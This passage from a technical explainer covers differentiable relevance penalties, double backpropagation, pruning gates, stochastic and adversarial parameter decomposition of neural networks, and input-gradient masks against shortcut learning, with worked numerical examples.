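Hobson wanted to use relevance to make a classifier rely on the animal instead of the snow, but his attempt on small images of digits failed. Training a classifier this way requires the derivative of the relevance with respect to the parameters θ, which is easy to compute by hand for the two-input network.

While the hidden unit is active, R₁ = v·w₁·x₁ and R₂ = v·w₂·x₂. Suppose the first input is unwanted and the developer penalises R₁², which starts at 4. At the starting values, the derivatives are

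- 2R₁·v·x₁ = 4 with respect to w₁,
- 2R₁·w₁·x₁ = 8 with respect to v,
- 0 with respect to w₂.

The penalty's derivative is largest with respect to v, which both inputs share. A gradient step of size 0.05 on the penalty alone changes w₁ from 2 to 1.8 and v from 1 to 0.6. R₁ falls from 2 to 1.08, as intended, but R₂ also falls from 1 to 0.6, although the penalty does not include R₂.

If training continues in very small steps without a task loss, v goes to 0 and w₁ goes to √3. The steps keep w₁² − v² at its initial value of 3, so v, the smaller weight, reaches zero first. The penalty is then zero, and so is the output on every input.

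In ordinary training, the task loss counteracts this by pushing v or w₂ back up. The developer can also treat v as a constant when differentiating the penalty. Then only w₁ shrinks, and R₂ stays at 1. But this requires knowing which weights process only the unwanted input, and in a deep network most weights after the first layer process many inputs.

### Double backpropagation

For a deep network, software has to compute these derivatives. Ordinary backpropagation runs the network forwards and then works backwards from the output, multiplying by weights and slopes. That backward pass is itself a computation whose result depends on θ, so it can be differentiated too. In double backpropagation, software records the backward pass, builds a penalty from its result, and runs a second backward pass through everything recorded.

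Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in 1992. They penalised the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that small changes to an example would have little effect on the loss. According to Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, they derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Modern software handles any architecture in a few lines:

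```
y = model(x)                            # forward pass
g = gradient(y, x, keep_graph=True)     # first backward pass, recorded
R = x * g                               # gradient × input
loss = task_loss(y, target) + lam * sum(mask * R**2)
loss.backward()                         # second backward pass, gives derivatives in θ
```

Here `mask` is 1 for inputs the model should not use and 0 for the rest, and `lam` is the penalty weight λ. Without `keep_graph`, the software would treat g as a constant. The program would still run and print a penalty, but the penalty would not affect the parameters.

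Training on a score that is itself a derivative requires differentiating a second time. The second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of a parameter and an input form a matrix, which has about 1.5 trillion entries for a network with 10 million parameters and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Training needs only the product of this matrix and one vector, made up of the current scores and inputs. The second backward pass computes that product directly, without building the matrix. Fel and colleagues make the same point about penalties on internal concepts.

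Double backpropagation still makes a training step take roughly twice as long. In ordinary training, each layer needs about three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for the gradients with respect to the activations and the weights. With double backpropagation, each layer needs about six, one in the forward pass, one in the first backward pass and four in the second, which has to go back through both earlier passes. Memory use also grows, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of both earlier passes.

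Penalising the gradients of all the outputs takes even longer. Etmann notes that a network with C outputs then needs C separate penalties, which multiplies the time by C. For activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, he gives an algorithm that reduces the calculations by about a third. It is faster to penalise the gradient of one random combination of the outputs at each step. If the combination's weights form a random vector of length 1, the average penalty over many steps is the full penalty divided by C.

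When the score concerns a single direction, such as the concept direction for snow, forward-mode differentiation avoids one of the backward passes. Alongside each activation, the software computes the rate at which that activation changes as the input moves in the chosen direction. In the two-input network, moving x₁ changes both the hidden unit and the output at rate 2. One forward pass gives the output and its directional derivative, and one ordinary backward pass then gives the derivatives in θ. Scoring thousands of pixels separately this way would take one forward pass per pixel.

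### The zero second derivative of ReLU

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so the slope's derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. This determines which parameters a penalty can change.

Suppose an encoder computes the activation a = c·x, and the rest of the network, the readout, computes s = w·ReLU(a + b). Let x = 1, c = 2, b = 1 and w = 3, so that s = 9. The gradient of s with respect to a is w = 3, and gradient × input is a·w = 6. Squaring each score and differentiating gives:

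| Derivative with respect to | Squared gradient | Squared gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight c | 0 | 36 |
| Readout bias b | 0 | 0 |
| Readout weight w | 6 | 24 |

Fel and colleagues derive that, for ReLU readouts of any depth, a penalty on the gradient changes only the readout's weights. The gradient is a product of those weights and the 0-or-1 slopes of the readout's units, and the encoder and the biases affect it only by switching units on or off. Gradient × input multiplies this gradient by the activation a, which the encoder computes, so penalizing it also changes the encoder.

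The choice of score therefore affects which solution training finds. A gradient penalty trains the readout to stop using the concept, while only the task loss trains the encoder. Training can also lower a penalty on gradient × input by making the encoder stop representing the concept. Developers who want the penalty to change only the readout can treat the activation factor as a constant when differentiating. This distinction doesn't apply to scores on pixels, because no encoder comes before the input.

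Switching units on and off also makes the penalty jump. In the example, the unit turns off when b falls below −2. At b = −1.99 the squared gradient is 9, and at b = −2.01 it is 0. The derivative with respect to b is zero at both points, so gradient descent on the penalty does not move b towards the solution.

Etmann proves that such jumps exist in both the inputs and the parameters, and argues that training on batches keeps them from causing much instability. Different examples cross the kink at different times, so each jump is small in the average. But the computed derivative is still wrong after averaging. Suppose the activation a is spread evenly between 0 and 4 across the data, and b = −2. The unit is on for half the examples, and the average squared gradient is 4.5. If b falls to −2.4, the unit is on for 40% of the examples and the average falls to 3.6. The average therefore changes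 smoothly with b, but the software computes a derivative of zero on every example, and so zero on average.

The missing part comes from the kink, where the slope jumps and its derivative is an infinitely narrow spike, or delta function. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation omits this spike. The paper studies networks whose output has to satisfy a physical equation, so their training loss contains their own derivatives, and it suggests that the omission may explain why ReLU networks fail at this task. Explanation losses that contain gradients have the same mathematical form. The omission may matter less for them in practice, because the task loss still trains the biases, and the weights still receive a useful derivative, but the computed gradient is not the gradient of the average penalty.

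Smooth activation functions restore the missing part. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. With softplus in the readout above, the squared gradient is 8.2 instead of 9, and its derivatives with respect to b and c are each about 0.77 instead of zero. The penalty now pushes the unit towards the flat part of its curve. The smaller gradient there may mean that the network has stopped using the concept, or only that the unit responds weakly to small changes.

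Making softplus sharper brings it closer to ReLU but concentrates its second derivative near the kink, so most examples again contribute almost nothing. Many modern networks use GELU, which is also smooth. Fel and colleagues used it in readouts for their bird classifier, so in those runs even the plain gradient penalty could have some direct effect on a trainable encoder.

### Which output to explain

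A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues recommend computing relevance for the logits. With two classes, the gradient of the first probability is

∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. For the same gradients of the logits, a squared penalty on the probability is therefore about 640 times stronger on the undecided example. The researchers argue that this is the wrong way round, because training examples that the model already classifies well leave more room for a restriction.

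The factor p₁(1 − p₁) also makes it easy to lower the penalty without changing the classifier's labels or the inputs it relies on. For example, doubling both logits raises a probability of 99% to 99.99%. The gradient of the logits doubles, but p₁(1 − p₁) falls by a factor of almost 100, so the gradient of the probability falls by a factor of almost 50.

Explaining a single logit also has a weakness, because the probabilities depend only on z₁ − z₂. A network could move the effect of snow from the wolf logit to the dog logit. Snow would then have zero relevance to the wolf logit but would still affect the decision. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

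The gradient of the loss, which Drucker and LeCun penalised, is less suitable for controlling what a model uses. For a squared error (f − t)² with target t, this gradient is 2(f − t)·∇f, which is zero whenever the prediction is exactly right. The snow-only solution to the wolf and dog example fits every training photograph, so the penalty is zero on all of them. Fel and colleagues prove that in any linear model with squared error, a penalty on the loss gradient is zero at every exact fit, including one that relies only on the unwanted concept.

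### Integrated and smoothed gradients

A gradient at a single point can be misleading, so some scores average it over many points. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the example x, then multiplies the average for each input i by x_i − x′_i. These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the example.

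For a linear readout on fixed activations, these refinements make no difference. Fel and colleagues prove that squared penalties on the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad differ only by a constant factor, which λ can absorb. If some best solution to the task ignores the concept, each penalty selects such a solution. The choice of score matters because real readouts are nonlinear and encoders change during training.

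Averaging also takes more time. Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per image. In training, the software must also record all 25 evaluations for the second backward pass.

Using one random point per example at each step takes less compute, but it changes the penalty. If two equally likely points give scores of 1 and 3, the square of the average score is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The difference is the variance of the estimate, which the penalty now includes. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the gradient more even along the line, without reducing the average score.

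Averaging gradients does not solve the ReLU problem either. Take f = ReLU(w·x + b) with w = 1, b = −1, x = 3 and a baseline of 0. The gradient is 0 on the first third of the line from the baseline to x and 1 on the rest, so the integrated gradient is 3·2/3 = 2, which equals f(3) − f(0). The true derivatives of this score are 3 with respect to w and 1 with respect to b. Automatic differentiation of the averaged gradients gives 2 and 0, because it misses the change in the average when the kink moves along the line. Hobson's baseline rule gives the same score of 2 with the correct derivatives, and so does running the network on x and on the baseline and subtracting the outputs.

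## Making the effect of removing a part differentiable

Subtracting the outputs of two runs also works for a network's internal parts. A developer can set one hidden unit to zero, run the network on the data again and see how much the error rises. But this takes an extra pass through the data for every unit. Gates, which scale a part by a number from 1 (intact) to 0 (removed), can make the removal gradual and avoid those extra passes.

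### A derivative in place of a removal

In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for a way to find and delete the least useful units of a trained network. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the error on the training set. They did not trust the size of a unit's outgoing weights, which can overstate its effect for the same reasons as path products can. A unit whose activity barely changes also does no more than a constant bias would, however large its weights are.

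To avoid one pass per unit, they imagined a gate α_i on every unit's output. Relevance is then the error at α_i = 0 minus the error at α_i = 1. If the error changed along a straight line between these two points, its slope at α_i = 1 would be enough to calculate the difference:

ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i, evaluated at α_i = 1.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every unit. The code doesn't need to include the gates, because they stay at 1 and, by the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a gate equals the unit's activation times the derivative of E with respect to that activation. Apart from its sign, the estimate is therefore gradient × input, with the hidden unit's activation as the input and the error in place of the output.

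The estimate fails with the squared error that Mozer and Smolensky used for training, because the slope of that error approaches zero as the output approaches the target. Penalties on the loss gradient have the same problem. With a target of 1, an example with an output of 0.9 counts ten times as much in the estimate as one with an output of 0.99. Mozer and Smolensky therefore measured relevance with the absolute error, whose slope has size 1 at any distance from the target, and kept the squared error for training the weights.

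They tested this choice on a task where the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs are off (the exception). A network with two hidden units learned to use one for the rule and the other for the exception. With the absolute error, the average estimated relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so that single pattern had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared-error estimate.

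In another experiment, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the answer. Either of two pairs of features was sufficient for the task. The researchers trained the network, deleted the input with the lowest estimated relevance, and repeated the process until two inputs remained. All 100 runs ended with one of the sufficient pairs, whereas random deletion would do so in 9.5% of runs.

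### Where the slope misleads

The straight-line assumption can be badly wrong. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tasks, a single input determined the answer. Removing it raised the error by 5.36, but the estimated increase was only 0.46. The input still ranked first because the estimates for the other three inputs were close to zero.

Saturation is one cause of such errors. Suppose a unit's effect on the output is tanh(3α). Removing the unit lowers the output from 0.995 to 0, but the slope at α = 1 is only 0.03 because the curve is almost flat there. The slope can also be too large. If the effect is ReLU(5α − 4), removal lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at α = 1 is 5.

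Redundant units cause a different problem, which a more accurate estimate cannot solve. When two units tie for a maximum, even the exact ρ is zero for both, but deleting both destroys the output. Mozer and Smolensky reduced this risk by deleting one unit at a time and recalculating ρ after each deletion, but a method that removes many parts at once has to test combinations.

### Gates that training can close

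Mozer and Smolensky kept relevance out of the training loss because, in their experience, two competing terms were hard to balance and training often ended in a poor compromise. Other researchers were adding penalty terms that made unnecessary weights decay. Later pruning methods returned to a combined loss, with gates that are adjusted during training.

The natural penalty is the number of open gates, known as the L₀ penalty. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. One solution is to make each gate random. Let a gate be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is

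p·L_on + (1 − p)·L_off,

where L_on and L_off are the losses with the gate open and closed. Its derivative with respect to p is L_on − L_off, which is exactly minus the effect of removal. For the saturated unit above, that effect is 0.995, and the slope of 0.03 no longer matters. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the probabilities, which is differentiable too. With a penalty of λ per open gate, training raises p when removing the part would increase the loss by more than λ and lowers it otherwise.

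Running the network with each of a million gates open and closed would again take too long. Louizos and colleagues published a practical approximation in 2018. At each step, it draws a random number for every gate and computes the gate's value as a continuous function of that number and a learned parameter. It then stretches and clips the result so that the gate's value is often exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary backpropagation can then adjust all the parameters at once.

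Random gates also test the removal of units in combination. Suppose the loss is 1 when both of two redundant units are closed and 0 otherwise, and each open gate adds a penalty λ of 0.1. The loss plus the penalty is 0.2 with both gates open, 0.1 with one open and 1 with neither open. Training therefore keeps one unit and removes the other. Which one it keeps depends on small differences at the start, so an open gate shows that the unit is sufficient, but not that the original network relied on it more than on the other unit.

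### Measuring a weight after removing it

Another approach keeps each gate at exactly 0 or 1 and measures the gradient while the gate is closed. *Hyperflux Pruning Reveals Importance* (Barbulescu, Alexoaie and Busoniu, 2025) defines a weight's importance as the increase in loss caused by pruning it. Hyperflux gives each weight w_i a parameter t_i and includes the weight only when t_i is positive. Because this switch has no useful derivative, the method treats its slope as 1 when computing gradients.

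For an absent weight, the gradient that pushes t_i upwards is

flux_i = −w_i · ∂L/∂θ_i, evaluated at θ_i = 0,

where θ_i is the value that the network actually uses in place of w_i. The flux is positive when moving from zero towards the stored value w_i would reduce the loss. Against it acts a constant pressure, γ/d, where d is the number of weights and γ sets the strength. If the average flux over the steps since removal exceeds the pressure, t_i eventually becomes positive and the weight returns. Otherwise it stays out.

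Pressure also lowers the parameters of weights that are present. These weights stay in the network only if training is making them larger fast enough, which is a weak sign of importance. Barbulescu and colleagues therefore use the first removal only to select candidates, and judge their importance by the flux afterwards.

The flux is still a slope, but it is measured with the gate closed (α = 0) instead of open (α = 1). For the effect tanh(3α), the slope is 3 at α = 0, about three times the true effect, and about 0.03 at α = 1. The overestimate is usually safer because it gives the weight a chance to return. Measuring over time also helps with redundancy. While one of two redundant weights is present, the other has no flux. If pressure later removes the first, the second receives flux and can return.

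Under constant pressure, the networks that the researchers tested settled at a stable number of weights. Over a wide middle range, that number followed a power law in γ, which let them adjust the pressure to reach a chosen size. The results below give classification accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and DeiT-Small, an image transformer:

| Network and data set | Weights removed | Before pruning | Hyperflux | Best other method tested |
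|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 94.72% | 95.26% | 94.52% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 98% | 78.32% | 77.7% | 78.01% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | 77.01% | 73.30% | 74.03% |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | 90% | 79.8% | 74.5% | 75.2% |

Hyperflux is therefore competitive with other methods but not clearly better. On DeiT-Small it used half as many training epochs as the best method. The researchers did not compare it with other methods that learn gates, because they could not find suitable code and benchmarks. The comparison therefore does not show whether Hyperflux's results come from measuring importance after removal. Training also takes at least a third of the computation of the full network, however many weights are removed, because every removed weight still needs its gradient.

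### Pruned networks that work in a different way

Pruning succeeds when the smaller network gives good outputs, but the neurons it keeps may not be the ones that mattered for a particular input. Earlier work had looked for the smallest group of neurons that reproduces the network's response. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar and colleagues (2021) found that pathways selected this way do not necessarily carry the input information that was critical to that response. They proposed selecting neurons by their contribution instead.

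For example, suppose a small network outputs A + B, where A = 1 and B = ReLU(1 − C). If C = 1 on some input, then B = 0 and the whole output of 1 comes from A. Removing both A and C changes B to 1, so the output is still 1. Keeping only B therefore satisfies the pruning objective perfectly, even though B contributed nothing to the original network's output on this input.

Keeping only A works just as well, so the objective does not distinguish between the two answers. A stricter test does so by leaving the parts outside the chosen group on by random amounts, rather than switching them off, and requiring the output to stay at 1 every time. Keeping only B now fails, because A adds a random amount to the output. Keeping only A also fails, because C is sometimes too weak to suppress B. The smallest group that passes is A, which produces the output, and C, which stops B from interfering.

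### Splitting the weights of a frozen network

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) turned this stricter test into a training loss. Unlike pruning, their method, SPD, freezes the target network and uses gradient descent to train only an explanation of it. SPD therefore cannot make a model stop using a concept, as penalties on concept reliance try to do. The model also cannot change its behaviour to satisfy the loss, although the explanation can still satisfy it in misleading ways.

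SPD first splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. It takes the component of the incoming activations along one direction, V_c, and passes that amount to the next layer along another direction, U_c. A weight matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a layer can perform more computations than it has units. Training finds the directions, so subcomponents need not correspond to individual neurons.

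For each input x, a very small network then predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1. Its only input is the amount that the subcomponent measures in the incoming activations. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the output. An importance of 0.95 allows removing at most 5% of it.

A training step works as follows:

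1. Run the frozen network on an input and record its output and activations.
2. Predict the importance g_c of each subcomponent from those activations.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and compute its gate, or mask, as m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c. The mask is then uniformly distributed between g_c and 1.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up to form new weight matrices, and run the network with these.
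5. Compare the two outputs, add the other losses and update the subcomponents and the small networks.

Writing the mask this way lets gradients pass through a random choice. Once r_c is drawn, m_c is an ordinary function of g_c with derivative 1 − r_c. If r_c is 0.3, raising g_c by 0.01 raises the mask by 0.007. The derivative is positive even when g_c is 0, so training can still raise the g_c of a subcomponent wrongly scored as unimportant.

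### What each loss prevents

Three main losses pull the explanation in different directions:

| Loss | What it penalises | Solution it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Subcomponents that give the right outputs on the data but do not add up to the network's weights |
| Reconstruction | Difference between the original output and the output with random masks | g = 0 everywhere |
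| Importance minimality | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some p > 0 | g = 1 everywhere |

Without the last of these, g = 1 everywhere would be a perfect solution. Every mask would equal 1, so nothing would be removed and the reconstruction would be exact. The explanation would then be that the network uses all its parts on every input.

If a subcomponent contributes 1 to an output and the reconstruction loss is the squared error (1 − m)², the loss averaged over the random numbers is (1 − g)²/3, which is lowest at g = 1. If a subcomponent contributes nothing, the error is zero for every g, so the loss doesn't favor a lower g. Adding a penalty of 0.1·g makes the best value of g 0 for the unused subcomponent and 0.85 for the useful one.

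The size of the penalty affects what counts as important. A subcomponent that contributes only 0.3 to the output also gets g = 0 in this example, because the error from removing it is smaller than the penalty for keeping it. The score g therefore measures how much of a part must remain given the penalty for keeping it, whereas Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measures how much the output changes when the part is removed.

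Random masks expose subcomponents that cancel each other, which setting each mask to g would not do. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both could be scored as unimportant if the masks were only ever set to g. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 4.5 and −1, and the output is wrong by 3.5. To avoid this error, training has to score both as important or find a decomposition in which they do not cancel.

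For the two redundant units behind a maximum, the same requirement means that at least one must be important, since removing both destroys the output. The minimality loss then makes the other one unimportant. This improves on the removal scores, which were zero for both units, but the choice between the units is arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that a subcomponent can count as causally important even though removing it alone leaves the output unchanged, if another part of the network compensates for its absence.

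The losses also cannot show which of two features a network uses if the two always occur together in the data. In the wolf and dog example, the snow signal s was always three times the animal signal a. Suppose a network uses only snow and outputs s/3. The true explanation is a single subcomponent that reads snow. A false explanation, in which the network recognises the animal, has one subcomponent that computes a and a second that computes s/3 − a. These two also add up to the original weights. The second is zero on every training photograph, so its importance is 0 and masking it never changes the output. All three losses are therefore as low as for the true explanation. A photograph of a wolf on grass would reveal the error, because s/3 − a would no longer be zero.

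Training uses one more loss, which masks the subcomponents of a single layer while the other layers keep their original weights. It has nearly the same ideal solution as the main reconstruction loss but gives less noisy gradients.

### Tests on networks with known parts

SPD replaced an earlier method from the same group, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD estimated importance from gradients and kept the k highest-scoring components for each input. Its results depended heavily on the choice of k, and a researcher usually doesn't know the right value in advance. Each component was also as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory.

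Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods on small networks whose expected parts they knew. One network compresses five inputs, few of which are active at once, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. It should have five parts, one for each input. SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, whose directions matched the true ones to three decimal places. Their average size was 0.993 times the true size, compared with about 0.9 for APD. When the researchers inserted an extra matrix that copies the two hidden values, SPD correctly added two subcomponents for it, but APD failed.

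Another network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so many neurons must process several inputs. SPD split the first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input. It split the second into 50 that were all active together, which the researchers interpret as one large part. APD had split the second matrix by input as well. The researchers believe a badly chosen k made APD's split wrong, but they did not know beforehand which split to expect, so this case is weaker evidence than the copying matrix.

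SPD also worked on a version with the neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. SPD's results still depended on the strength of the minimality penalty and, in the multi-layer networks, on the random starting values. A penalty that was too weak let one input activate many subcomponents, while one that was too strong pushed the importance of useful subcomponents well below 1 and made reconstruction worse.

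### Moving to transformers

Applying the small importance networks to language models created a new problem, because the importance of an activation can depend on its context. If both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" produce the same activation, an importance network that reads only that activation must score them equally, even though the second is likely to matter more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, added a small attention network so that each importance score could depend on the surrounding words and their positions.

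The first test of SPD used a two-layer model that had learned to copy. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. SPD recovered the expected two steps. At the token after the special one, the model records which token came before. At the final position, it then finds the token that followed the special one and copies it. Five of the six matrices examined needed one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11, since one direction is not enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

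They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. Suppressing one direction active on "Woods", or two active on Bryant's names, sharply lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and barely affected the other athlete's. With the "Woods" direction suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

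With so little data, most of the model's weights are irrelevant to the loss. Christensen and Smith found that the explanation could use these spare weights for new computations that reproduce the outputs with fewer parts. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at each step, so that the subcomponents had to work with the remaining original layers. Nobody knows the true parts of GPT-2, so their main evidence that this succeeded is the suppression test.

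### Why random masks were not enough

Random masks are unlikely to find the worst combination. Suppose an explanation marks 100 subcomponents as unimportant, of which 50 contribute 0.1 to an output and 50 contribute −0.1. With random masks these contributions mostly cancel, and the average squared error is 0.08. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones gives a squared error of 25, about 300 times the average, but random masks would practically never do this.

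In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added adversarial masks, which gradient ascent adjusts within the limits set by g to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The explanation is then trained against these masks as well as random ones. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It also penalises subcomponents that are active very often, to encourage the separation of unrelated computations. Any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents becomes an extra component with an importance of 0, so the masks can include or remove it too.

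They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 were active at each position in a text. Doubling or quadrupling the number available hardly changed the number in use. By contrast, in transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a layer with many rarely active units, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is evidence that VPD does not keep splitting the same computation into ever narrower pieces.

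The reconstruction is far from exact. The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71. With random masks, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. With the masks set to the importances themselves, it was 2.99, equivalent to 9% of training. VPD still balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders with their standard training. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although VPD performed better when tested on an objective it had not been trained on.

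Stronger adversaries broke the explanation. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67, so after 320 steps the masks had destroyed most of the model's behaviour, even though they changed only parts rated unimportant in the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. They also saw signs that some subcomponents still combined two unrelated computations, one for positive and one for negative activations.

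The clearest evidence for adversarial masks comes from a single sentence, "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers froze the subcomponents and searched for the smallest set that preserved this prediction. When they tested candidate sets only by setting the masks to the importances, they found six subcomponents. When they also used random and adversarial masks, they needed 150. Each set's probability for "her" depends on how the remaining subcomponents are masked:

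| Subcomponents kept | Masks equal to importance | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six passes the test with random masks and even predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does. Only the test with the adversary shows that the set leaves out much of the computation. The six do correspond almost exactly to the strongest routes in the larger set, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb. Removing one of them from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". But it is a mistake to conclude that everything else is unimportant, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on finding small subnetworks has the same problem.

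They still used gradients multiplied by activations to draw the connections between subcomponents. This method has the same weakness as Mozer and Smolensky's estimate. When an attention layer puts almost all its weight on one word, the softmax that distributes the weight is saturated, and the gradient understates the effect of removal.

A decomposition can also guide a direct edit of the frozen model. The researchers chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its output direction with one that favours the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights on examples of the desired behaviour. The manual edit disturbed other text less than a LoRA trained on 10 examples did across the whole data set, but it disturbed the words around the emoticons more. A LoRA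 trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder.

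## Training a model on which inputs it may use

Bushnaq and colleagues had to find a subcomponent that produced the behavior they wanted to change before they could edit the emoticon model. A developer often knows something simpler, namely which parts of an input should not affect the answer. For example, a radiologist can point to the hospital tag on a chest X-ray without knowing anything about the network that processes it. An explanation loss on the inputs uses such knowledge as a training signal.

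### Masks on the input gradient

Ross and colleagues record this knowledge in a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter in example n and 0 otherwise. Their loss has three terms:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁·Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂·Σ_i θ_i²

- The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to that class.
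- The second term is the explanation loss. It takes the derivative of the log probabilities with respect to each input, keeps only the derivatives at masked inputs, and squares them. Training on it requires double backpropagation.
- The third term penalises large weights.

Ross and colleagues could also have designed the loss to require large gradients at the inputs that should matter. They decided against this because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

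They summed the log probabilities of all the classes because this worked best in practice. With two classes and logits z₁ and z₂, the gradient of the sum is (1 − 2p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂). The factor 1 − 2p₁ has size 0.98 when one class has a probability of 99%, and it is 0 when both have 50%. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on confident predictions, the opposite of a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself. It also vanishes if the model gives both classes 50% on every example, which may help explain why accuracy fell to chance when λ₁ was too high.

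Developers usually choose settings like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference.

Their best-known experiment uses Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When trained and tested on the original digits, it scored 96% on the test images. Masking the squares brought test accuracy back to that level.

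A toy data set shows more directly that the position of the mask matters. Each image has 25 coloured pixels, and two rules separate the classes equally well: whether the four corners have the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all have different colours. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. With the corners masked, it learned the top-row rule. This required masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or on 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images.

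Masks can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. But masking the corners, which forced the network to learn the harder rule, lowered accuracy when examples were scarce.

### Finding other solutions without a mask

If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, the same loss can be used to generate alternative models. Ross and colleagues train a model normally and mark the inputs with the largest gradients, typically at least two thirds of the maximum. They then train a new model with these inputs masked, add its most important inputs to the mask, and repeat. They stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

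On the toy images, the second model used the top-row rule and the third did no better than guessing, which correctly suggested that there were only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later models relied on the grey squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about religion, the models had high training accuracy but unstable test accuracy. The method only produces candidate models, and an expert still has to decide which one relies on acceptable features.

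### What changes with the score

A gradient penalty treats each pixel separately. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition to control combinations of pixels as well. This method splits the values in every layer into a part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part γ that covers everything else. The value of β at the output is the group's score.

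Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −3 to a ReLU unit, and the unit's rule replaces a contribution β with ReLU(β). The first input alone scores 2, and the second alone scores 0. Together they score ReLU(−1) = 0, which differs from the sum of their separate scores because the inputs interact. The method computes β during the forward pass, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation.

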